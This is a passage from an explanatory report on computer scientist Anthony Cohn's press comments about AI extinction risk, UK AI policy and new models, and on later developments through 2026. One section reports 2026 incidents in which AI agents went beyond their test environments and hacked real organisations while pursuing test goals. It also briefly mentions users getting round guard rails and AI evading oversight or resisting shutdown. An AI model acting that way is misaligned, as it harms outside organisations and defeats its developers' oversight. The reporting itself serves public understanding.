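# Anthony Cohn's public comments on AI risk, UK AI policy and new AI models

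## Who is Anthony Cohn, and how do his comments reach the public?

Anthony Cohn, usually known as Tony, is a computer scientist and Professor of Automated Reasoning at the University of Leeds. Since 2023 British journalists have often quoted him in news about artificial intelligence, mostly through the Science Media Centre (SMC), a UK press office that collects scientists' comments on breaking stories and sends them to reporters. His SMC comments cover warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, British AI policy, and new models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

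Cohn took his first degree and doctorate at the University of Essex, where he studied under Pat Hayes. In the late 1970s, Hayes argued that AI needed a formal account of everyday physical knowledge, such as how liquids spill and what holds a cup up. After Essex, Cohn spent ten years at the University of Warwick and moved to Leeds in 1990. He founded a research group there on knowledge representation and reasoning, according to his University of Leeds staff profile, *Professor Anthony (Tony) G Cohn*. Researchers in that field write facts in a formal language, usually some kind of logic, so that a program can draw conclusions from them.

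The group's best-known work is the Region Connection Calculus, a set of terms for describing how two regions of space relate (apart, touching, overlapping, one inside the other) without distances or coordinates. If a key is inside a drawer and the drawer is inside a desk, a program using the calculus can work out that the key is inside the desk. Cohn and his co-authors introduced it in a 1992 conference paper, which won that conference series' Test-of-Time award in 2020. He has also worked on more practical problems, including how to combine utility companies' records of buried pipes and cables. He edited the journal *Artificial Intelligence* from 2007 to 2014 and is a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, hence the "FREng" after his name in press comments.

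More recently he has turned to testing systems that other people build. Leeds seconded him half-time to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, where he became lead on foundation models. His project there evaluates these models' commonsense reasoning, the inferences about space, time and other people that adults make without noticing. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has also funded some of his evaluation work.

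A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. A developer trains an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model then answers a question by producing a likely continuation, piece by piece, which can still be false. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a false statement as fact, for instance by citing an article that doesn't exist.

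Two other terms come up often in Cohn's comments and in the news he responds to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, so people who disagree about how close it is may mean different things by the term. "Frontier AI" is the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Nicole Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* that the line between foundation and frontier models is fuzzy. She also pointed out that the frontier moves, so restrictions on a capable model might lapse once somebody builds a better one.

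### The 2023 paper on test results

On 14 April 2023 the journal *Science* published "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI", a policy paper by Ryan Burnell of the University of Cambridge, Cohn and 14 other researchers. The paper is about how developers report their AI systems' performance. Developers usually test a system on a benchmark, a large set of problems with known answers, such as chest X-rays on which experts have marked the abnormalities. The system may learn from some of the X-rays and is then tested on others without the marks. The developers count how often it is right and publish the total as a single figure.

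The University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, an account of the paper, explains that that figure can hide poor results in a minority of cases. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic tool on 1,000 scans, 950 from one ethnic group and 50 from another. If the tool reads 98% of the first group's scans correctly and only 40% of the second's, it still scores 95% overall, and a doctor who sees only the overall score has no warning that the tool gets most of the second group's scans wrong. The same thing can happen with a rare disease. Cohn gave the example of a system for deciding credit card applications, which may agree very well with past decisions and still be biased against a minority of applicants. He warned that people "could end up trusting a system when they shouldn't".

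Burnell blamed the problem on incentives. Researchers get published, win challenges and climb leaderboards by beating the best previous score, so they focus on the overall score and have little reason to look hard at where a system fails. To address this, the paper set out four guidelines, which include breaking results down in detail by type of problem wherever possible and releasing all recorded evaluation results, including failures, so that others can rerun the analysis. With the individual results, other people can look for weaknesses using breakdowns the developers may not have thought of.

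Cohn said that "many, often exaggerated, claims" about AI performance and supposed progress towards AGI had made it more important to know what a new system could and could not do. He has addressed that question in several press comments made within days of a model's launch.

### How an SMC round-up works

The SMC publishes its round-ups as web pages, each headed "expert reaction to" some piece of news. Each page lists comments from named people, followed by their declared interests. Journalists can use any of the comments. The SMC's Australian counterpart says so on Scimex, its site for reporters ("Feel free to use these quotes in your stories"), and adds that the views are the experts' own.

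Cohn contributed to at least eight of the Science Media Centre's round-ups between March 2023 and August 2025. The dates below are those of the events:

- 14 March 2023, OpenAI releases its model GPT-4: *expert reaction to OpenAI announcing GPT-4*
- Early May 2023, news breaks that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has left Google: *expert reaction to Geoffrey Hinton quits google over risks posed by AI*
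- 30 May 2023, AI scientists and company heads publish a one-sentence warning about extinction: *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*
- 26 October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gives a speech on AI: *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*
- 1 November 2023, governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit issue a joint declaration: *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*
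- 13 January 2025, the British government publishes a plan for AI and growth: *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan*
- January 2025, DeepSeek releases its model R1: *expert reaction to new AI Chatbot DeepSeek*
- 7 August 2025, OpenAI launches GPT-5: *expert reaction to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT-5*

Cohn has spoken to the media about AI since at least June 2016, when he gave two live interviews about its progress. Leeds publicised them in *Professor Tony Cohn discusses artificial intelligence live on talkRADIO*.

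Most contributors to these round-ups are university researchers, with a few people from professional bodies, charities and companies. Sunak's speech drew comments from 22 people and GPT-5 from five. Some people contribute repeatedly, including Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath and Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, who each appear in four of the eight round-ups that include Cohn. A round-up gives the opinions of some well-informed people who were free to write that day. It doesn't survey the field, so counting how many contributors hold a view would reveal little about what AI researchers in general believe.

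The experts comment quickly. Liakata's comment on GPT-4 refers to a technical report "released yesterday". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was among those who commented on Sunak's speech, and Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), on another site, carried his remarks by 3.56pm the same day. The Science Media Centre's Bletchley page prints one contributor's comment twice, which also looks like a result of haste. When Cohn gave his opinion of GPT-5, he had watched OpenAI's presentation but said he had not yet been able to use the model.

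The Science Media Centre asks each contributor to declare their interests, but not everyone replies, and the answers depend on what people think is worth mentioning. Cohn's declarations have varied. He declared no conflict when he commented on Hinton in early May 2023, but the centre's page on the extinction statement at the end of that month lists his secondment to the Turing Institute. He did not declare the secondment when he commented on Sunak's speech, although his job title there named the institute, but he did declare it for Bletchley a few days later. When he commented on the government's plan of January 2025, he declared that he was a UK researcher supported mostly by public money. This was his most useful declaration, because the plan was partly about how much public money AI should get.

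None of this suggests anything improper, and holding public research posts is a weaker interest than owning a stake in an AI company. But declaration forms don't cover a scholar's interest in his own approach. Cohn has spent his career on explicit, rule-based reasoning, and LLMs succeeded with a different method. When he says that AGI will need more than LLMs, and lists traditional reasoning methods among the missing parts, he is endorsing his own field. He may still be right, and people who build LLMs have the opposite bias and much more money at stake.

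### From the round-up to the newspaper

Editors shorten the quotes after they are released. Cohn's comment on the Bletchley declaration is a good example because both versions survive. He sent the Science Media Centre eleven sentences, a little over 300 words. He first welcomed the declaration as a first step, then noted its wide international backing, and only then said it was long on vision and short on detail. Later he listed dangers that already existed, such as faked material before elections, and called them more urgent than the distant risks of AGI, which he thought the declaration focused on.

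Techopedia's *Bletchley Declaration*, a collection of reactions on a technology news site, used three of Cohn's eleven sentences. It credited the SMC and printed his words accurately, but it put the fourth sentence first, followed by the second and third. The quote therefore opens with his criticism and omits both his welcome and his ranking of the risks. The article does include a similar ranking from Rashik Parmar, head of the British professional body for computing, who says that disinformation is more pressing than speculation about existential risk. Readers would not learn from the article that Cohn shared much of this view.

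Other outlets did much the same. City A.M.'s *AI*, a news story whose full headline includes the phrase "doom mongering", used a comment by Elena Simperl of King's College London from the same round-up. It reduced her praise for the declaration's global reach to a single quoted word, "encouraging", and gave her criticism a full sentence. Journalists short of space tend to pick the comments with some conflict in them, so the SMC's text is a better source for Cohn's views than the news stories that quote it.

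A round-up can also lead to longer conversations, or at least shortly precede them. The trade magazine The Engineer put questions about DeepSeek to Cohn and two others in its *Expert Q&A*, after all three had contributed to the SMC's page on it. *Chinese AI Model Shocks the World*, a 2025 feature, quotes him calling DeepSeek's engineers "very clever about how they used the compute power they had", words that do not appear in his SMC comment.

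### What the comments are good for

Even uncut, Cohn's comments are short. The longest of the eight, on Hinton, runs to about 800 words, which leaves room for his conclusions and some of his reasons but hardly any evidence. In his comment on DeepSeek, he told the Science Media Centre that the model had been weaker than a rival at some kinds of spatial reasoning in his own preliminary experiments, but he gave neither the tasks nor the scores. When he discusses the future, he gives no dates for "not imminent" or "a long way" and puts no probabilities on anything, so it is hard to say afterwards exactly how right or wrong he was.

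Repeated comments are better evidence of Cohn's views. If he makes the same point about a resignation, a prime minister's speech and a new chatbot, months apart, he probably believes it and is not just reacting to the news. Sometimes his research also supports a comment. In his GPT-4 comment to the Science Media Centre, he objected that overall performance figures do not show which problems a model fails on, and the *Science* paper made the same argument at length a month later. He presumably had the paper in mind when he wrote the comment.

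Cohn's silence on a topic is much weaker evidence of his views than what he says, because somebody else chose the subject. The SMC also seems to send contributors a list of questions. Jeff Dalton, then at the University of Glasgow, answered questions about GPT-4 under headings, including one on whether it provided a "fix" for earlier models' hallucinations. More than two years later, Mike Cook of King's College London answered nearly the same question about GPT-5, along with others on AGI and artificially generated training data. Cohn doesn't use headings, but his GPT-5 comment covers all of those topics. On the extinction statement, one contributor's headings include a question about whether to worry about existential risk "or more imminent risks". If Cohn received the same list, the ranking he gave was his own, but the SMC had already presented the two kinds of risk as alternatives.

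## Does Cohn think AI could wipe out humanity, and which risks does he put first?

Cohn has never ruled out that AI might one day threaten human survival, but he has said several times that the threat is not close and that the harms AI can already do are more urgent. He gave his reasons in two comments in May 2023.

Cohn's first comment followed Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google at the start of that month. Hinton had helped to develop the methods behind systems such as ChatGPT, so his warnings made headlines. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he says that, as far as he can tell, chatbots are not yet more intelligent than people but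 "soon may be". Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported his worry that it would be hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing the technology, and Cohn used the same phrase in his comment.

The second comment was a response to the Center for AI Safety's 30 May *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged the world in a single sentence to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. UKTN's *AI extinction warning* reported that some people in British AI agreed, while others thought the signatories were overstating the risk. The sentence gave no scenario or date. Nello Cristianini complained to the Science Media Centre that anyone who saw a specific path to the deaths of eight billion people ought to explain it.

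### Why he thinks the danger is not close

Cohn concluded from the limitations of LLMs in 2023 that AGI was not imminent. He told the Science Media Centre that their inability to make complex plans reliably as real-world conditions changed was a more serious obstacle to AGI than their hallucinations. In his comment on Hinton, he added that an LLM might perform amazingly well and then make a "schoolboy error" in the next sentence.

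Cohn expected AGI to arrive eventually, probably from a mixture of systems, including the older reasoning methods from his own field and robots or other machines with a physical presence. If he is right, better LLMs alone would not show that AGI is near, because other necessary parts might still be missing.

Cohn also wrote that humans ultimately set the goals of present AI systems, and that this "remains a strong safeguard". But he acknowledged that somebody could give a system a dangerous goal, by accident or out of malice. The damage would then depend on what the system could do. A chatbot that only produces text can do less harm by itself than a program with access to a bank's payment system.

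Cohn still said that the time to start planning for much more powerful AI was "certainly now", because international agreements take years, as they do for disease and nuclear war. He sounded slightly more doubtful that the danger would ever come when he commented on Hinton. He saw no "immediate or even medium term" existential threat, and wanted regulators to be ready for "when or if that time comes".

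Cohn concludes that extinction is far off because AGI is far off, but that follows only if nothing less than AGI could cause it. In the same round-up, Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, thought existing AI might produce enough disinformation and fake evidence to tip a conflict into nuclear war, or to persuade people to ignore climate change until it was too late. Cohn also worried about disinformation, but as a threat to what people believe and how they vote. He may well be right that it wouldn't end civilisation, since Thomas's scenarios need a lot else to go wrong, but he doesn't give an argument for this.

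### The harms he puts first

Cohn raised misinformation in all four of his 2023 comments on AI risk. LLMs write fluently and readers often can't tell their text from a person's, so anybody who wants to influence voters can produce fake news more cheaply than before. He also warned that biased training data may lead a system to give biased advice. Developers add "guard rails", safeguards meant to stop a model from producing harmful text, but he pointed out that users can often get round them with clever prompts.

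His other main worry was that people trust AI too much. He told the Science Media Centre that people tend to believe what a computer tells them and to credit it with human qualities it doesn't have. This makes the other problems worse, because most of the harm from a made-up citation or a biased recommendation comes when somebody acts on it without checking.

Cohn's remedy is to treat AI as an assistant. In his comment on Hinton, he gave the example of doctors who use an LLM to draft replies to patients but stay in control and are responsible for the text that goes out. He repeated the rule in his extinction comment, and in October 2023 told the Science Media Centre that people should treat AI systems "as assistants rather than authorities, unless certifiably so". The phrase "unless certifiably so" suggests that people could trust a system more if it passed some kind of certification, though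 he did not say what certification would require.

The rule works best when the user could have done the job unaided. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is much less likely to notice a mistake than a doctor checking a draft. Cohn would advise that patient to check the answer against a reputable source, which is sensible, but many people won't do it.

Techopedia left out the part of Cohn's Bletchley comment that ranked risks by urgency. He told the Science Media Centre that short-term risks were "more urgent to address than possible, but still distant" risks from AGI. Somebody could agree with that ranking, and think that election fakes needed attention that year, but still think extinction is the far greater danger. Cohn gave no probability for extinction, so it is unclear how much weight he gives it.

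### Cohn among the other experts

Several people in the extinction round-up were more dismissive than Cohn. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield said there was no existential threat, nor any evidence for one. He argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from systems already used in policing, job interviews and airports, which researchers had found to be inaccurate and prejudiced. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Turing Institute, where Cohn also worked, thought big technology companies were using talk of superintelligent machines as a "distraction technique", because people who see AI itself as the danger pay less attention to the companies that build it and the decisions they make.

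Cohn doesn't make either argument. He never calls the long-term risk false, and he doesn't discuss why company heads signed the statement. Aitken's suspicion may be justified in some cases, but it wouldn't show that the warning is false, since a company can have a selfish reason for repeating a true warning. It also fits Hinton poorly, because he had just quit his job at one of those companies.

Thomas took the opposite view from Sharkey. He knew of no compelling reason why a computer could not do anything a human brain can, and asked his readers to imagine many superintelligent aliens with internet access. If nobody can prove that the aliens couldn't find a way to eliminate humanity, he argued, it is prudent to treat them as a threat. This standard is very easy to meet, because hardly anyone can prove that a hypothetical disaster is impossible. But Thomas did identify a weakness in the sceptics'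 case, since Sharkey's observation that there was no evidence of a threat is less reassuring if the evidence would appear only once it was too late to act.

Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham developed that point in October 2023, after Rishi Sunak's speech on AI. She told the Science Media Centre that the world must not wait for evidence of harm, and that safeguards had to be in place well before anyone was close to certain that superintelligence was coming. She said this applied especially to openly released models, because developers can't track how people use them afterwards. She added that society was already behind in dealing with AI's present harms and must not fall behind on existential risks too.

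Wheeler wasn't answering Cohn, but her argument challenges anyone who puts near-term harms first. Cohn's comment on the same page partly answers it. Like her, he wanted international negotiations on regulation to begin immediately, and he rejected Sunak's view that governments should wait until they fully understood the technology. He and Wheeler may still disagree about what ministers and officials, whose time is limited, should work on first. Cohn's order of priorities is safe only if governments can agree on rules and enforce them before AGI arrives, and he didn't estimate when either would happen.

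Of the experts, Maria Liakata probably has the view closest to Cohn's. She said in the extinction round-up that people should discuss and reduce the risk of extinction, but that the most severe and immediate dangers came from human misuse of AI.

### Did AI fakes disrupt the 2024 elections?

Cohn's near-term worries include elections. At the time of the Bletchley summit, he said that AI-generated text and deepfakes (fabricated images, recordings or videos, usually of real people) had the "potential to disrupt the democratic process" in the elections due in 2024. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford was more alarmed. He had told the Science Media Centre in May 2023 that he saw no obstacle to people flooding social media with high-quality misinformation.

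Researchers who studied the elections afterwards found much less disruption than this. Some of the best evidence comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Turing Institute, which monitored the votes in the UK, France and the European Union in mid-2024. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) gives one count of just 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. The American campaign had far more, though still a moderate number, according to a later CETaS report quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) describes examples from around the world, including networks of automated accounts that posed as voters and spread false celebrity endorsements.

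Sam Stockwell, who led the CETaS work, summarised it for a parliamentary committee in January 2025. His *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* reported no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He gave two main reasons. These falsehoods were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened existing views and won over few undecided voters.

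Studies from outside the Turing Institute have similar findings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* covers every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. Half of them involved no attempt to deceive. Even the year's best-known fake, of President Biden's voice, was the work of a Democratic consultant who said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI. US regulators fined him $6 million (Michigan Public, 2024).

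The broader explanation in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) is that political persuasion is very difficult whatever the tools. They cite an experiment in which researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. Cohn was right that LLMs make propaganda cheaper to write, but that cost was never the main obstacle, because a propagandist still has to reach undecided people who are busy with other things and change their minds.

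There are still grounds for worry. Stockwell found that some voters could no longer tell whether the election material they saw was genuine. One British candidate received online abuse after a false rumour that he was an AI invention, and people made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said they were distressed. A small effect would also be hard to detect in a close local race, where fewer fact-checkers are watching. The threat also kept changing. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and efforts to feed false material to chatbots during that year's elections.

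Cohn wrote only that disruption was possible, and one fairly quiet year can't refute that. Many AI researchers shared his concern, and Simon and Altay cite a survey in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. But the elections were his leading example of why near-term risks were more urgent, and that example turned out weaker than he and most of his colleagues expected.

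### The safeguards since 2026

Incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have since tested the two safeguards in Cohn's extinction comment: human-set goals and limited actions. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had gone beyond their test environments and affected real organisations or people, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

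Experts quoted in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem* thought the models had aggressively pursued the goals people gave them, rather than spontaneously deciding to attack anyone. If so, Cohn was still right in 2026 that humans set the goals, but this offered less protection than he had suggested. He had allowed for people accidentally giving a system a dangerous goal. Here the developers wanted the agents to do well in a test, and the danger came from the methods the agents found for doing so.

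Limiting what a system can do also proved a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people have to set up the restrictions correctly. Human error led to Anthropic's incidents, which were less serious than OpenAI's, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The assistant rule is also hard to apply to agents, because an agent may act before anyone checks its work, whereas a doctor can read a draft before it goes to the patient.

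These incidents fell far short of human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to become much better at evading oversight, resisting shutdown and planning over long periods, among other things. In 2023, Cohn had named planning as the serious deficiency.

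### The extinction debate in late 2026

By autumn 2026 some prominent researchers disagreed that the danger was distant. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

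Others gave higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records an estimate of about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures are personal judgements made under different assumptions, and nobody has a method for checking them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Three years earlier, Cohn had called such risks "certainly not imminent". Humanity's survival since then is little evidence of who is correct, because it would probably have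 survived those years even if the pessimists were right about the odds.

Much of the new alarm is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, each perhaps faster than the last. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow this process if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Cohn didn't discuss this possibility in his 2023 comments on extinction, although Thomas thought it inevitable that people would use AI to develop AI further. Cohn expected AGI to need several ingredients besides LLMs, which suggests a long wait if human researchers have to find and combine them. If LLMs can do much of that research, the wait could be shorter, even if he is right about the ingredients.

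Specialists disagree on how likely this is. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided on the risks, the timing and whether it could happen at all.

Cohn's priorities still looked ordinary among AI researchers in early 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. Extinction was not the main answer, as the team explained in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But this question, like Cohn's ranking, shows only what people put first. Someone who answers "misinformation" may also think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving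 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI.

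## What has Cohn asked of British AI policy, and what came of it?

Cohn thinks governments have time to prepare for much more powerful AI if they start early. In October 2023, November 2023 and January 2025, he commented on British policy, each time welcoming the government's plans and asking for more. As of December 2026, Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

### Sunak's speech, October 2023

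Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society six days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. He warned that AI could help terrorists build weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity might lose control of it. He announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test new models, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave two reasons for not legislating yet. His government preferred to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He therefore wanted the state to learn how to test AI first. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, because a detailed law written for the chatbots of 2023 might not have covered the AI agents that caused trouble in 2026.

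Cohn thought the difficulty of getting regulation right was "all the more reason to start now". He told the Science Media Centre that any framework would have to be international as well as national. In the meantime he wanted guidelines for responsible deployment. Even if nobody could enforce them, they would show companies what rules to expect. He also thought regulation might stimulate innovation. Nicole Wheeler suggested one way this could happen. She said safety requirements were so vague that developers could not tell whether their products met them, so clear rules would appeal to industry.

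Brent Mittelstadt criticised the delay more sharply. He called Sunak's claim that we do not understand AI "overly bleak", because much research already existed on how it works and whom it harms. He also denied that laws have to wait for a technology. Europe's Data Protection Directive set rules for automated decisions in 1995, and discrimination law applies whatever tools an employer uses. If governments only react, he argued, companies decide what is possible and the state deals with the consequences afterwards. His argument is a good one for harms such as discrimination, where people already know what they want to forbid. It is less helpful for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown, because somebody still has to decide which tests would reveal it.

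Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath agreed with Sunak. He wanted action on fake news and fraud, but thought it too early to regulate for existential threats while leading researchers disagreed about them. He also cited his own group's research on "emergent abilities", skills that language models seem to acquire without being trained for them. The group attributed these skills to the models' memory, command of language and ability to copy a pattern from a few examples. He concluded that the models had no hidden reasoning powers and that people could deploy them without worrying about hidden dangers.

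His caution about extinction fits much of what Cohn said, since Cohn also put present harms first. But Wheeler's warning against waiting for evidence of harm applies to his argument too, and findings about 2023 models reveal little about later ones. Hacking skill is also dangerous however a tool acquires it. By December 2026, AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.

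Cohn welcomed AISI and its promise to publish its evaluations. He also asked for research on how to certify AI systems, and for steps to stop expertise from resting only with large international companies, which he thought mattered for safety as well as the economy. His Leeds colleague Kieran Zucker was less satisfied. Zucker pointed out that Sunak had said AI companies should not mark their own homework, but seemed content to let them continue.

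### The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

At the summit on 1 and 2 November, governments including those of the United States, China and Kenya signed a declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that they would work together on the risks. The declaration did not bind them to any particular rules.

Cohn found the declaration light on detail. He told the Science Media Centre that the degree of regulation should match the risk, but admitted that risks "may not always be apparent or easy to estimate". This is a serious difficulty, because a regulator cannot match its rules to a risk it has not noticed. He also said that chatbot users should be told clearly that they are not talking to a human, and that the public urgently needed educating about AI's limitations.

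He also wanted further agreements on who is responsible for a system once it is in use. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that a small firm built on a large company's model, and the tool recommends the wrong dose. The hospital, the firm and the large company could each blame the others.

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought the declaration continued "down the road of voluntary regulation", which he expected to be insufficient. He contrasted it with a recent American executive order that put binding requirements on developers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Marc de Kamps, also at Leeds, doubted that stricter measures would work. He argued that experts would never agree on where useful technology ends and risky technology begins, so nobody could enforce a ban on the risky kind.

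### The AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government published a plan to make AI a source of economic growth. The government promised more public computing power, "growth zones" for the industry and tens of thousands of new AI professionals by 2030.

Cohn called the announcement "very welcome" but warned against treating AI as a "magic panacea". Most of his comment was about the shortage of people. He told the Science Media Centre that a PhD takes about four years and it was already 2025, which made training so many people to that level by 2030 "almost impossible". He called the plan's flagship scholarship scheme, which was for 100 students, a drop in the ocean. Even if the scheme had taken 100 new students every year from 2025 to 2029, it would have trained 500 people, or 2.5% of a target of 20,000.

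Britain could recruit from abroad instead, but Cohn said high visa fees and the surcharge migrants pay towards the National Health Service put people off. At the time the surcharge was £1,035 a year for most adults, so a researcher coming for five years owed £5,175 upfront, on top of the visa fee. He added that master's courses, including many on AI, had recently lost a lot of students, and that people largely blamed changes to the visa system.

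Adam Leon Smith, of the British professional body for computing, agreed that tens of thousands of people were needed but was more hopeful about finding them. He proposed retraining the over-50s, supporting apprenticeships and attracting the half a million women he said were missing from the industry. Most AI professionals do not need a doctorate, so Cohn's arithmetic casts more doubt on the supply of researchers than on the target as a whole. Cohn was right that the scholarship scheme could make almost no difference to either.

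Cohn also wanted humans "closely involved in all safety and other critical applications", because generative AI hallucinates and nobody can be sure when it will fail.

### Has Britain passed an AI law?

UK regulators still apply existing laws on matters such as data protection, product safety and employment, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (September 2026). A government spokesperson conceded in the article that these laws might not always be enough.

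Ministers have since moved further from legislating. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. British copyright law would also do little about a model trained in California.

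On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law and said that testing before release should not be legally required. Constantin reported that he told the BBC Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with foreign cars and medicines. Whether it would work for AI depends on how much the companies want British customers, which neither man can be sure of.

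The government's reason for waiting has changed. In 2023 Sunak said Britain did not understand AI well enough to regulate it, and in 2026 Reynolds said Britain might be cut off from it. Reynolds and Cohn agree that national rules are not enough, but Cohn wanted both national and international rules.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. For example, the state has no statutory right to examine a model before release, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The MPs also found the arrangements for liability and redress inadequate, so Cohn's request for clear responsibility is still unmet.

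A narrower measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is further along and was going through the House of Lords in October. It is meant to protect services such as health and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment, tabled on 19 October, to help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read a new clause in the same bill much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, the bill could give ministers some of the powers that Reynolds does not want in a dedicated AI law.

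### What became of AISI?

AISI opened in November 2023 and grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of government money. Sunak had said it would explore every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said it would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination, which other parts of his department handled.

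Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the institute had always done. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's announcement, which put bias and misinformation within its remit. The renamed institute does address some present harms, including fraud and child abuse. But the institute Cohn had welcomed no longer prioritises biased outputs, which were among the risks he called urgent at the time of Bletchley.

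AISI has at least partly kept the promise to publish. In November 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart released the results of their pre-launch tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AISI had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026 and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is substantial expertise outside the large companies, which Cohn had asked for, though AISI still depends on those companies for access.

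The companies give that access voluntarily. Narayan described weeks of work with the developers and the American government to "retain" it, and officials fear that creating a regulator would endanger it, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Sunak set up the institute so that Britain would understand AI before regulating it, but the institute's need for access is now an argument against regulation.

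Certification has made less progress. AISI can report that a model is dangerous, but it is not a regulator and cannot keep the model off the market. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims as one of its ten gaps. Narayan has promised only to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help with such checks.

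### International agreements since Bletchley

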